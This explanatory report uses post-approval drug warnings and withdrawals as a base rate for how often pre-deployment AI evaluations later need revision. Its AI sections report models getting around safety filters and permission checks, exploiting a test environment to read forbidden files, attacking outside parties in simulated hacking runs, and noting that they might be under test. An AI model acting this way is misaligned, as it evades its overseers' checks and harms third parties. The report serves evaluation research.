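# Post-approval drug safety events as a base rate for pre-deployment AI evaluations

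## What are drug safety actions and pre-deployment AI evaluations?

A drug safety action is a step that a regulator or a manufacturer takes when a medicine already on sale turns out to carry a risk that its instructions left out or understated. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a medicine there. Actions range in severity from adding a line to the prescribing information to taking the product off the market. A pre-deployment AI evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. The company that built the model usually runs the test, sometimes with invited outsiders.

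In both medicine and AI, people test a product on a small scale, reach a conclusion about its safety, and then let far more people use it. Decades of records show how well those conclusions held up for medicines. In the best-known American study, about one in three new drugs was later subject to a significant safety action. The record for AI models is short and patchy. Whether the drug record can supply a first guess for AI depends a good deal on what a drug approval and a model release are. Some writers take the comparison further and propose an FDA-style regulator for AI.

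### From animal tests to the pharmacy

Montelukast is an asthma medicine that went on sale in 1998. In March 2020, about 22 years later, the FDA gave it a boxed warning, its strongest label warning, for psychiatric effects that include agitation, depression and suicidal thoughts. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* (Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the everyday drugs with boxed warnings. The usual sequence of drug testing shows how a risk can go undetected.

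Testing starts with animals, generally of several species, according to the Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?*. Animal studies can reveal gross toxicity, such as liver damage, malformed offspring or a lethal dose. They are poorly suited to detecting a problem like montelukast's, because animals cannot report suicidal thoughts. If the animal results look acceptable, the company applies to the FDA to begin human trials. Reviewers then have 30 days to examine the toxicity data, manufacturing details and trial plans, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide for the public. They can block a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, though they rarely do.

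In phase I, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, over several months. They adjust the dose and watch for immediate reactions. This is enough to find the most common side effects and a dose that people can tolerate. A reaction that affects one person in a thousand will probably not appear.

Phase II trials enroll up to several hundred patients with the disease and last from several months to two years. Researchers learn more about side effects and use the results to design the next trials, but the groups are still too small to establish whether the drug works. Most of the safety evidence comes from Phase III trials, which follow 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. A control group lets researchers separate the drug's effects from illness that would have happened anyway. The FDA describes these trials as more likely than the earlier ones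 to show rare or long-term side effects, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The agency estimates that roughly 70% of drugs move on from phase I, 33% from phase II and 25 to 30% from phase III. At those rates, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. Any rate of later problems among approved drugs therefore covers only this small, heavily screened group and excludes the problems that testing caught.

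A company with good phase III results (the FDA's guide gives two large controlled trials as the norm) then applies for permission to sell the drug. Approval is a judgement that the drug's benefits outweigh its known risks for the patients who will take it, and the FDA regularly approves drugs that it knows can kill. Boxed warnings are evidence of this. Rajendran and colleagues classified 216 new or revised boxed warnings from the FDA's database of labelling changes, covering January 2015 to January 2024, by the evidence behind them. For 47 of them, the evidence came from studies done before the drug went on sale, including a handful in animals.

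The other 169 warnings, or 78%, rested on post-marketing studies. That percentage is a share of warnings, most of them revisions of older boxed warnings, and doesn't show how many approved drugs ever receive one.

Evidence of this later kind comes partly from phase IV studies, which follow approval and typically involve several thousand volunteers. According to Texas Woman's University's *Clinical Trials Phases*, the FDA requires some of these studies and the drug's maker agrees to others. Much of the rest comes from reports on ordinary use that doctors, patients and manufacturers send to incident databases. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that some harms are nearly impossible to anticipate before release, especially in groups that the trials barely covered or when doctors prescribe a drug for a different condition.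 Their example is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. An incident database helped reveal it, and health authorities responded with a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

### What the FDA can do after approval

The FDA has several responses to a newly recognised risk. From mildest to most severe they are:

1. A safety-related label change. The label is the official prescribing information that comes with the product. The change may be as small as one more entry in the list of side effects.
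2. A safety communication. The FDA tells doctors and patients publicly about a new or emerging risk, sometimes while it is still investigating.
3. A boxed warning. The FDA introduced these in 1979, and the name comes from the black border around the text. A boxed warning is "incremental" if the FDA adds or strengthens it after approval.
4. Restricted distribution. Only certain prescribers, pharmacies or enrolled patients may handle the drug. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes birth defects, is on sale in the United States under such a scheme.
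5. A safety withdrawal. The maker or the regulator removes the drug from the market because of harm. Drugs also leave the market because they sell badly, and those departures do not count.

The order is approximate because a safety communication often accompanies one of the other steps. The main American studies combine three of the five steps (safety withdrawals, incremental boxed warnings and safety communications) into one outcome, which this report calls a postmarket safety action. It excludes routine label changes, which are far more common.

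The FDA can add a boxed warning to a drug without a new discovery about its risks. The federal rule that Rajendran and colleagues cite requires only a plausible link between the drug and a serious hazard, not proof of causation. For example, the FDA had little new data when it added a boxed warning to montelukast to reinforce its earlier warnings. Nine of the entries in Rajendran and colleagues' review were removals of boxed warnings. One of these was the warning about leg and foot amputations on the diabetes drug canagliflozin, which the FDA removed in 2020 after newer trials pointed to a lower risk than the label had described.

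### From training run to release

On 1 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a large language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions in areas such as biology, for customers the company has vetted. Anthropic also released a system card, a document in which a developer explains how it tested a model, what it found and why it considers the release acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both forms and is more than 200 pages long.

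Anthropic first trained the model on text from the internet, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. During training, staff tested saved copies of the model, called snapshots. One was a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The training data extend to June 2026, and Anthropic released the model to the public at most three months later. By comparison, phase III of a drug programme alone takes one to four years.

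Capability tests measure what a malicious user could do with the model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace the rare specialists needed to invent a new one. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology exercises, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where human experts average 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Biologists who worked with the model rated how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median rating was 2.

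None of these numbers is decisive alone. Anthropic's staff weighed them together and judged that the model had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, though they acknowledged some uncertainty. Anthropic (2026) had been more direct in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind these thresholds, and conceded that the science of evaluation cannot yet give decisive answers. The company had supported a long laboratory trial in the hope of better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the trials finish.

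Behaviour tests measure what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. In an automated audit, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5, a model from July, and less than in Mythos 5, the model's direct predecessor. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model got around a safety filter or a permission check, apparently to finish a user's task.

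Safeguard tests check the protections around a model, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Testers try to defeat these protections with "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get forbidden help from the model. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked, as it does when nobody sees a side effect in a phase III trial.

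Outside testers partly check the developer's work. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but METR, an independent evaluation group, also examined the model. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another partner found the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

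The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, shows more clearly how much a second tester can add. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises with an off-limits target planted nearby. Astra never attacked that target, whereas its predecessor, at its highest reasoning setting, had done so in 55.4% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside parties in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet. No real system was within reach in either version. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have formed a more favorable view of the model.

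Outside evaluators also get little time for testing. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had three days with Astra. It found little misbehaviour but did not draw strong conclusions from that, partly because the model so often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

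AI evaluations resemble drug review least in who makes the final decision. The FDA decides whether a drug can be sold, whereas an AI developer decides whether to release its own model. Anthropic describes outside testers' views as one input to its launch decision, and earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated officer. The company can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and a ninth, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

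Developers face some outside constraints. California, New York and the European Union have moved to make developers of the most advanced models publish their risk frameworks, though this doesn't require them to get permission to release a model. Governments can also pressure companies informally. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to.

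### Base rates and the question

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a group of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case. Suppose a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 8:15 train will be late. It was late on 12 of the last 60 working days, so the base rate is 20%. But snow is forecast, and the train was late on four of the five snowy days in that record, which raises the estimate to 80%. Both figures are valid, but the second comes from days that are more like tomorrow and is based on only five cases. Approved drugs are a large reference class for AI models and have a long history, but their similarity to AI models is doubtful.

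For that class, the question is what share of the safety conclusions accepted at release will later need serious revision, and how soon.

For a drug, the conclusion is the approval together with the risks on the original label, and a postmarket safety action can serve as a proxy for serious revision. For an AI model, the conclusions are judgements like Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher weapons threshold. "Serious" is harder to define for AI models, but some changes plainly do not qualify. For example, two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected mislabelled charts and spelling in the model's *System Card* (2026).

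Other changes are harder to classify. In late July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk", meaning risk from the model's own misdirected behaviour. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from this source to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating rose by one step on a verbal scale, less than three months after Fable 5 came out. This could be equivalent to a boxed warning or to one more listed side effect, and the field has no agreed rule for deciding which.

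How soon revisions come matters as much as the share of drugs that get them, because a count misses any revisions made later. In 2019, after twenty-one years of sales, montelukast had not yet received its boxed warning.

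## How often, and how soon, do approved drugs need new warnings or withdrawal?

Every study of approved drugs misses some late warnings like montelukast's, because researchers have to end follow-up at some date. They also have to choose which events to count and which drugs to include. These three choices explain most of the variation in published estimates of the share of drugs affected, which range from about 1% to about 70%, with 95% in one small group of cancer medicines.

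### The newest American count

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) tracks the 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 and records the date of each drug's first postmarket safety action through the end of 2024. Over a median follow-up of 12.1 years, 130 of the drugs (23.2%) had at least one such action.

Nearly all of these drugs stayed on sale. According to AJMC's news report on the study, *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, 1.4% of the 560 drugs (about eight) left the market for safety reasons, 14.5% received an incremental boxed warning and 13.8% had a safety communication. The percentages add up to more than 23.2% because some drugs had more than one kind of action.

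A safety communication can concern a very rare harm. On 9 November 2026, the FDA (2026) issued one because GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, may raise the risk of a rare type of optic nerve damage. The agency also required new label text. In a study like Doernberg's, this would count as a safety action for every drug in the class on the same day, with the same weight as a withdrawal.

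Doernberg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a reform, the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, had made a difference. The act let the FDA order companies to run safety studies after approval, and let it impose label changes when negotiations failed. They split the drugs by approval date at 25 March 2008, when the law took effect. Of the 164 drugs approved before that date, 34 (20.7%) had a safety action within five years of approval, compared with 57 (14.4%) of the 396 approved later.

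That drop could be due to chance, since the later rate was 0.69 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.47 to 1.02. When the researchers adjusted for differences in the kinds of drugs approved, they estimated that actions came *earlier* after the law, but that interval also included no difference.

The change in timing was clearer. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. According to AJMC, the authors suggest that the law's deadlines for negotiating label changes could be responsible, though they did not design the study to establish causes.

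Across both groups, 91 of 560 drugs (16%) had a safety action within five years. This is probably the cleanest base rate in the literature because all 560 drugs had a full five years of follow-up, so there is no need to estimate outcomes for the newer ones. Another 39 drugs had their first action after five years, and that number will grow as the drugs of the 2010s get older.

### Where "one in three" comes from

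The best-known figure is higher, at 32.0%. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) counted the same safety actions for the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. They found that 71 of the drugs had at least one. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for the middle half it was between 2.5 and 6.0 years. The 71 drugs had 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals.

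Doernberg and colleagues' 560 drugs should include nearly all of these 222, since the two periods overlap. If the two teams counted the same way, at least 71 of the 130 affected drugs in the newer study come from the older group. That leaves at most 59 of the other 338 or so, or about 17%.

Some of this gap arises because the newer drugs were followed for less time. A drug approved in 2019 had five years of follow-up, whereas the youngest drug in Downing and colleagues' study had six and the median was 11.7. But the five-year rates, which cover the same length of time for every drug, also look lower for the newer drugs (with the caveat above about chance). A reasonable range for this composite is therefore roughly a quarter to a third of new drugs over about a decade, with the recent cohorts nearer a quarter.

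### How 10.2% and 20% can both be right

An older study, *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), gives two answers that look contradictory. Lasser, Allen and colleagues searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a compendium of official drug labels, by hand for boxed warnings added after a drug first appeared in the book. They also included safety withdrawals from government lists, but not safety communications.

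The FDA approved 548 new chemical drugs between 1975 and 1999. Of these, 45 acquired a new boxed warning and 16 left the market. Five did both, so 56 drugs, or 10.2%, were affected. Lasser and colleagues also estimated that the probability of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years was higher, at 20%.

The 10.2% is the unadjusted share of drugs that had had an event by the time the study ended. By then a drug from 1975 had been on sale for about 25 years and a drug from 1999 for about one. Statisticians call the younger drug's record *censored*, meaning that the researchers know it had no event up to a certain date but don't know what happened afterward. Counting it as a drug that never has an event makes the rate too low, while excluding it discards the information that it went its first year without one.

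The Kaplan-Meier estimate is the standard way to use such incomplete records. Suppose there are 100 drugs, of which the regulator approved 20 twenty years ago and 80 ten years ago. The calculation goes like this:

1. During their first ten years on sale, 10 of the 100 drugs receive a boxed warning (two of the older drugs and eight of the newer ones). The chance of getting through the first decade without a warning is 90/100, or 0.90.
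2. For the second decade, only the older drugs provide any information, and 18 of them are still free of warnings. Two of the 18 now receive one. The chance of getting through the second decade, for a drug that has survived the first, is 16/18, or about 0.89.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.80, so the estimated chance of a warning within twenty years is 20%.

The plain count in this example is only 12 out of 100 because most of the drugs have not had a second decade yet. Of the 20 older drugs, four ended up with a warning, which matches the higher figure of 20%. Real analyses repeat the step on every date an event occurs instead of once a decade. If researchers are still observing n drugs that have had no event so far, and d of them have one on a given date, the researchers multiply the running probability of "no event yet" by (1 − d/n).

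In Downing and colleagues' study, the Kaplan-Meier estimate at ten years was 30.8%, and the plain count over the whole study was 32.0%. The two figures are close because most of the drugs had already been on sale for about a decade.

Only drugs approved in the mid-1970s had close to 25 years of follow-up by 2000, so the far end of Lasser and colleagues' curve is based on a handful of old drugs. Their 20% estimate also assumes that drugs approved in the 1990s would have the same problems, at the same pace, as those approved in the 1970s.

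### What happened when the researchers looked again

That assumption turned out to be too optimistic. Several members of the same team later extended the work to all 748 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 2009. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees to speed up its reviews. Over up to sixteen years of follow-up, 21.2% of drugs approved before the law received a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 26.7% of those approved after it.

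The difference was statistically significant, according to a co-author, Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*. Frank and colleagues could not show that the law caused it. Over 25 years, Public Citizen's *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014) puts the chance for a newer drug at one in three. (Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group whose health research arm took part in both studies, and it has long argued for slower approvals.)

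The 21.2 figure is the more surprising one, because it is higher after sixteen years than Lasser and colleagues' estimate for twenty-five. It covers drugs approved between 1975 and 1992, which they had also studied. The two teams may have collected warnings somewhat differently, and the FDA also likely became quicker to issue them. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that boxed warnings rose steeply after 2004 in a separate cohort of 522 drugs approved between 1996 and 2012. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in 2004, and the FDA responded by strengthening its safety surveillance. By the end of that study, 75 of the drugs (14%) had received a boxed warning after approval.

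A drug's chance of a later warning depends on how hard the regulator looks for problems as well as on the drug. A Kaplan-Meier estimate corrects for short follow-up, but not for changes in how hard the regulator looks during that follow-up.

Longer observation also raises the median delay, because a ten-year study cannot record a twenty-year delay. Lasser and colleagues estimated that half of all new boxed warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of a drug's introduction. In the extended study, half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years. Downing and colleagues' median of 4.2 years is shorter than either, partly because their drugs were younger and partly because they counted safety communications as events.

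The delay between approval and a new warning may also be a poor measure of how long a harm took to discover. Lasser and colleagues list six ACE inhibitors, a family of blood-pressure drugs, that all received the same warning against use in pregnancy. The delays range from 1.5 years for benazepril to 11.7 years for captopril. Adding each delay to the drug's approval date places all six warnings in the 1993 edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*. One conclusion about the whole family therefore accounts for six of the 45 drugs with new boxed warnings, and their delays differ only because the FDA had approved the drugs in different years. A cohort of several hundred drugs thus contains fewer independent pieces of evidence than its size suggests.

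### Withdrawals alone

Withdrawals are the least ambiguous event and by far the rarest. In both American studies of drugs approved since 2001, about 1.4% were withdrawn for safety reasons (three of Downing and colleagues' 222 drugs and about eight of Doernberg and colleagues' 560). The share was 2.9% in Lasser and colleagues' study and 4.3% in Frank and colleagues' longer one (32 of 748 drugs, according to The Hospitalist).

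Drugs approved in 1997 account for much of that last figure. Wolfe points out that eight of the 39 drugs the FDA approved that year eventually left the market. Those eight make up a quarter of all the withdrawals in a 35-year period, although the 1997 approvals were only about one-twentieth of the drugs. The eight included three antibiotics, a statin and an appetite suppressant, and Wolfe considers none of them a breakthrough.

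In *How safe are new drugs?*, Lexchin (2014) found that 22 of the 528 new drugs Health Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) had left the market by October 2013. The share was between 3.9% and 4.4% in each five-year group of approvals, but each group had only five to seven withdrawals, so a sizeable change could easily have gone unnoticed. The 22 include two drugs that left because they didn't work well enough to justify their risks and one that left because of doubts about how its maker had run the trials. Without these three, the share is 3.6%. For Europe, Lexchin cites 16 withdrawals among 289 drugs, or 5.5%.

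Half of the Canadian withdrawals happened within 1,271 days of approval, or about three and a half years. Remoxipride, an antipsychotic, was withdrawn after 231 days, while synthetic salmon calcitonin was on the market for more than 21 years before it was withdrawn over concern about cancer. Eleven of the 22 drugs had a serious safety warning before withdrawal, and the other eleven had none.

In Lasser and colleagues' American data, half of the withdrawals came within two years, while boxed warnings typically took much longer. PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group, gives a median of five years for withdrawn drugs. By either figure, withdrawals tend to come early in a drug's life, so short follow-up probably does not explain all of the recent fall to 1.4%.

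Many patients can take a drug before it is withdrawn, even when the withdrawal comes soon after approval. Lasser and colleagues report that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998. Three of the five had been on sale for less than two years.

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) found a much longer delay. They collected every medicine they could find that any country had withdrawn because of harm, almost all of them between 1953 and 2013. The median time from launch to first withdrawal was 18 years, or 10 years for products launched after 1960. For those later products, the median time was four years from launch to the first published report of the harm, and three years from that report to the first withdrawal.

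This design can't be used to calculate a rate because it doesn't count the medicines that stayed on sale. It also includes very old products that reached the market before modern testing. Onakpoya and colleagues found that delays were shorter for more recent launches, and they attribute faster reporting mostly to better monitoring. But some of the trend comes from the review's end date, since a drug launched in 2003 cannot have a twenty-year delay in a review that ends in 2014.

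Their review does show how much withdrawal depends on the regulator. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Tolcapone, a Parkinson's drug that can damage the liver, is an example from the national cohorts. Canadian sales ended after 408 days, so Lexchin counts it as a withdrawal. In the United States it stayed on sale with a boxed warning for the same problem, so Lasser and colleagues count it as a warning.

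### Cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases

The highest percentages come from two special groups of drugs. One is cancer drugs given accelerated approval, which rests on a stand-in measure of benefit, with confirming studies due afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 such drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, 36 of them (69.2%) had at least one later safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years.

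Mooghali and colleagues' rate is much higher than Doernberg and colleagues' 23.2% because they also counted new entries in the "warnings and precautions" section of the label, which covers serious risks that do not merit a boxed warning. Of the 52 drugs, 33 received such an entry, six (11.5%) received a new boxed warning, four (7.7%) had a safety communication and two (3.8%) left the market. Under the narrower definition, between 6 and 12 of the drugs (12% to 23%) had a postmarket safety action, depending on how much the categories overlap. That is no higher than Doernberg and colleagues' rate.

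In American law, orphan drugs are mostly treatments for diseases that affect no more than 200,000 people in the country. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, examined 214 of them, approved from 1999 to 2018, with a median follow-up of 6.7 years. The share with a safety-related label change was, by coincidence, also 69.2%, but here that includes any such change, even a new side effect added to the list. Severe events affected 14.5% of the drugs. Most of these events reinforced boxed warnings that the drugs had carried since approval, and only eight drugs (3.7%) acquired a boxed warning for the first time. No drug left the market permanently, though ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, went off sale for two months in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots.

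In some groups of drugs, almost every drug eventually gets a new warning. In *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues (2025) examined 37 cancer drugs that had been on sale for at least ten years. Of these, 35 (95%) had gained at least one entry under warnings and precautions, and 14 (37.8%) had gained a boxed warning. The average label started with 5.1 warnings and precautions and had 8.5 after ten years. New ones were added more slowly as the drugs aged, but 30 of the 37 drugs gained at least one after their fifth year.

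### Why the answers differ so much

The table sets the main studies side by side, starting with the broadest American cohorts.

| Study | Drugs and approval years | Follow-up | Event counted | Share of drugs affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 new US drugs, 2001–2019 | Median 12.1 years | Withdrawal, incremental boxed warning or safety communication | 23.2% overall; 16% within 5 years | For actions in the first 5 years: median 3.1 years before the 2007 reform, 1.8 after |
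| Downing and colleagues | 222 new US drugs, 2001–2010 | Median 11.7 years | Same as above | 32.0% | Median 4.2 years |
| Frank and colleagues | 748 new US drugs, 1975–2009 | Up to 16 years for the comparison | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 21.2% before the 1992 law, 26.7% after | Half of boxed warnings after 12 years |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 new US drugs, 1975–1999 | Up to 25 years | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 10.2% observed; 20% estimated over 25 years | Half of all changes within 7 years; half of withdrawals within 2 |
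| Lexchin | 528 new Canadian drugs, 1990–2009 | 3 to 23 years | Withdrawal | 4.2% | Median 3.5 years |
| Onakpoya and colleagues | 462 withdrawn products, worldwide | Withdrawals to 2013 | Withdrawal | No rate possible | Median 10 years for launches after 1960 |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | At least 4 years | Any of the above actions, or a new warning or precaution | 69.2% | Median 2.2 years |
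| Fan and colleagues | 214 US orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Median 6.7 years | Any safety-related label change | 69.2%; severe events 14.5% | Mean 4.0 years to first severe event |
| Stefanovski and colleagues | 37 US targeted cancer drugs, 1997–2013 | At least 10 years | New warning or precaution | 95% | 81% received one after year 5 |

The rate depends most on which event is counted. Among the 52 drugs in Mooghali and colleagues' paper, over the same period, 3.8% left the market, 11.5% received a new boxed warning and 69.2% had an action of any kind. Someone could make the FDA's approvals look reliable or unreliable by accurately quoting only one of these figures.

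Nearly all drugs get some safety-related label change, so researchers count these changes per year instead of the share of drugs affected. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* cites a cohort of 382 drugs approved between 1997 and 2016. Drugs on the standard pathway averaged 0.68 safety-related label changes a year, or one about every 18 months, while drugs on an expedited pathway averaged 0.94, or one about every 13 months. The most serious parts of the label, such as boxed warnings, changed 48% more often for the expedited drugs.

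The length of follow-up has a smaller but still large effect. With longer follow-up, Doernberg and colleagues' figure rises from 16% at five years to 23.2% at the end of the study, and Lasser and colleagues' rises from 10.2% to 20%. The mix of drugs can matter as much. ecancer's *Cancer drugs show low risk of postmarket safety events* reports that 60% of psychiatric drugs in Downing and colleagues' cohort had a later safety event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases.

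### Which drugs were more likely to need action

Several teams looked for features known at approval that predicted later safety problems. Downing and colleagues compared event rates after adjusting for the other features they had recorded. Psychiatric drugs had 3.8 times the event rate of the comparison drugs. The rate was 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval and 1.9 times as high for drugs that the FDA approved close to its review deadline. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the event rate of the rest.

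Doernberg and colleagues measured the time to first action for the 260 drugs approved after October 2013. For "breakthrough therapies", which the FDA reviews faster because they may be much better than existing treatments, the first action came in a tenth of the time (a time ratio of 0.10). The ratio was 0.22 for drugs with the "fast track" label, another programme for serious diseases. Reviews of more than 400 days were also associated with earlier action (0.16). This fits Downing and colleagues' finding about very short reviews, since drugs that get through review quickly may have raised fewer questions.

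Orphan drugs took about eight times as long to have their first action (time ratio 8.29), though the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 28. The authors, quoted in AJMC, explain that harms are difficult to detect when few people take a drug, so the longer time should not be read as a sign that orphan drugs are safer.

Drugs with known safety problems at approval tend to have more later. In Fan and colleagues' study, orphan drugs that already carried a boxed warning at approval had about eight times the risk of a later severe event, and drugs intended for long-term use had 2.7 times the risk. Mooghali and colleagues' cancer drugs fit the same pattern, although the numbers are tiny. Four of the 12 drugs with a boxed warning at approval later received another, while two of the 40 without one later received their first.

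Actions also tend to come sooner and more often when the FDA requires studies that look for harm. Doernberg and colleagues found that the first action took about a third as long to arrive when the FDA had ordered a safety study at approval. Among the accelerated cancer drugs, 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis had a later action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA presumably asks for such studies when it is already worried about a drug, so these figures reflect both the search for harm and the existing reasons to suspect it.

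The evidence on biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, is contradictory. Downing and colleagues found that biologics had nearly twice as many events as conventional small-molecule drugs, but Doernberg and colleagues found that small molecules had their first action in about a quarter of the time that biologics did. The studies covered different periods, and Downing's team counted every event while Doernberg's timed only the first. In Stefanovski and colleagues' study of cancer drugs, small molecules gained more ordinary warnings than antibodies did but fewer boxed ones, which suggests that the type of event matters too.

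## What does a later warning say about the original approval?

The percentages so far treat every safety action as the same kind of event, but the reasons behind the actions differ. There are at least four:

1. Doctors discover a harm that nobody had seen before approval. Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination is an example.
2. A known harm turns out to be more common or more severe than the first trials suggested. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* compares early and updated reports of the same cancer drug trials, and concludes that the early ones tend to understate how much more harm the new drug does than its comparator.
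3. The drug reaches new patients and harms them. The FDA first approved epoetin, an anaemia drug, for people with kidney disease. Thirteen years after approval, researchers reported deaths and tumour growth in a trial of breast cancer patients taking it for anaemia caused by chemotherapy, according to Bennett, Hoque and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*.
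4. The regulator changes its standards or its emphasis. Montelukast's boxed warning, which the FDA added with little new data, belongs mostly here.

A later finding shows that an approval was wrong only if the FDA would have refused the drug, or approved it for far fewer people, had it known. A change in standards doesn't show this, because the facts about the drug are the same. Harm in a new group of patients doesn't change the judgement for the original group. A previously unseen harm means the label was incomplete, but most such harms are too rare or too mild to have affected the approval. Whether a known harm that turns out to be worse would have affected it depends on how much worse it is.

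Nobody seems to have sorted the large cohorts this way, and it would be hard to do. According to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, label changes draw on everything from animal studies to single case reports, and there is no record of how the FDA weighs that evidence. Withdrawals are the closest thing to a formal reversal. In Doernberg and colleagues' cohort, about eight of the 130 drugs with a safety action, or 6%, left the market. Someone forecasting whether an AI developer's decision to release a model will prove wrong should therefore start from a much lower base rate than someone forecasting whether the developer's description of the risks will need revision.

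Even a withdrawal can have more than one cause, as two well-documented cases show.

### Troglitazone and liver failure

Troglitazone, sold as Rezulin, was a diabetes pill that made the body respond better to insulin. Its maker applied for FDA approval on 31 July 1996 and received it on 29 January 1997, and sales began that March, according to *The Pioglitazone Trek via Human PPAR Gamma*.

In the American trials, 2,510 patients took troglitazone and 475 took a placebo, according to the US National Institutes of Health. ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells, rose to at least three times the normal limit in 1.9% of patients on the drug (48 people) and 0.6% of those on placebo (about three). Two patients on the drug developed jaundice.

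The worst readings were more alarming than the average. In *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)*, Wolfe pointed out that ten patients had ALT levels above ten times the normal limit, and five of those were above twenty times. All five recovered because their doctors were monitoring them closely and stopped the drug. Wolfe reasoned that if even one in five such patients kept taking it in ordinary practice, about one user in 2,500 might go into liver failure. Wolfe made this calculation with hindsight, in March 1999, after dozens of patients had died, but it used only trial data that the company had before approval.

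In December 1996, the FDA's outside advisers barely discussed the liver and unanimously backed approval. Wolfe says the company's briefing papers had described important enzyme rises as about equally common on the drug and on placebo. An FDA medical officer did object to approval in detail, as the journalist Willman reported.

Reports of severe liver injury began soon after the drug went on sale. The first label warning came in late October 1997, about seven months after launch, with advice to test each patient's liver three times in the first six months. In December the recommended number of tests rose to seven. That month Glaxo Wellcome withdrew the drug from the British market because it and the British government thought the risks outweighed the benefits. In the United States, the FDA and the manufacturer instead agreed on four safety changes to the label, according to the Los Angeles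 Times (2000).

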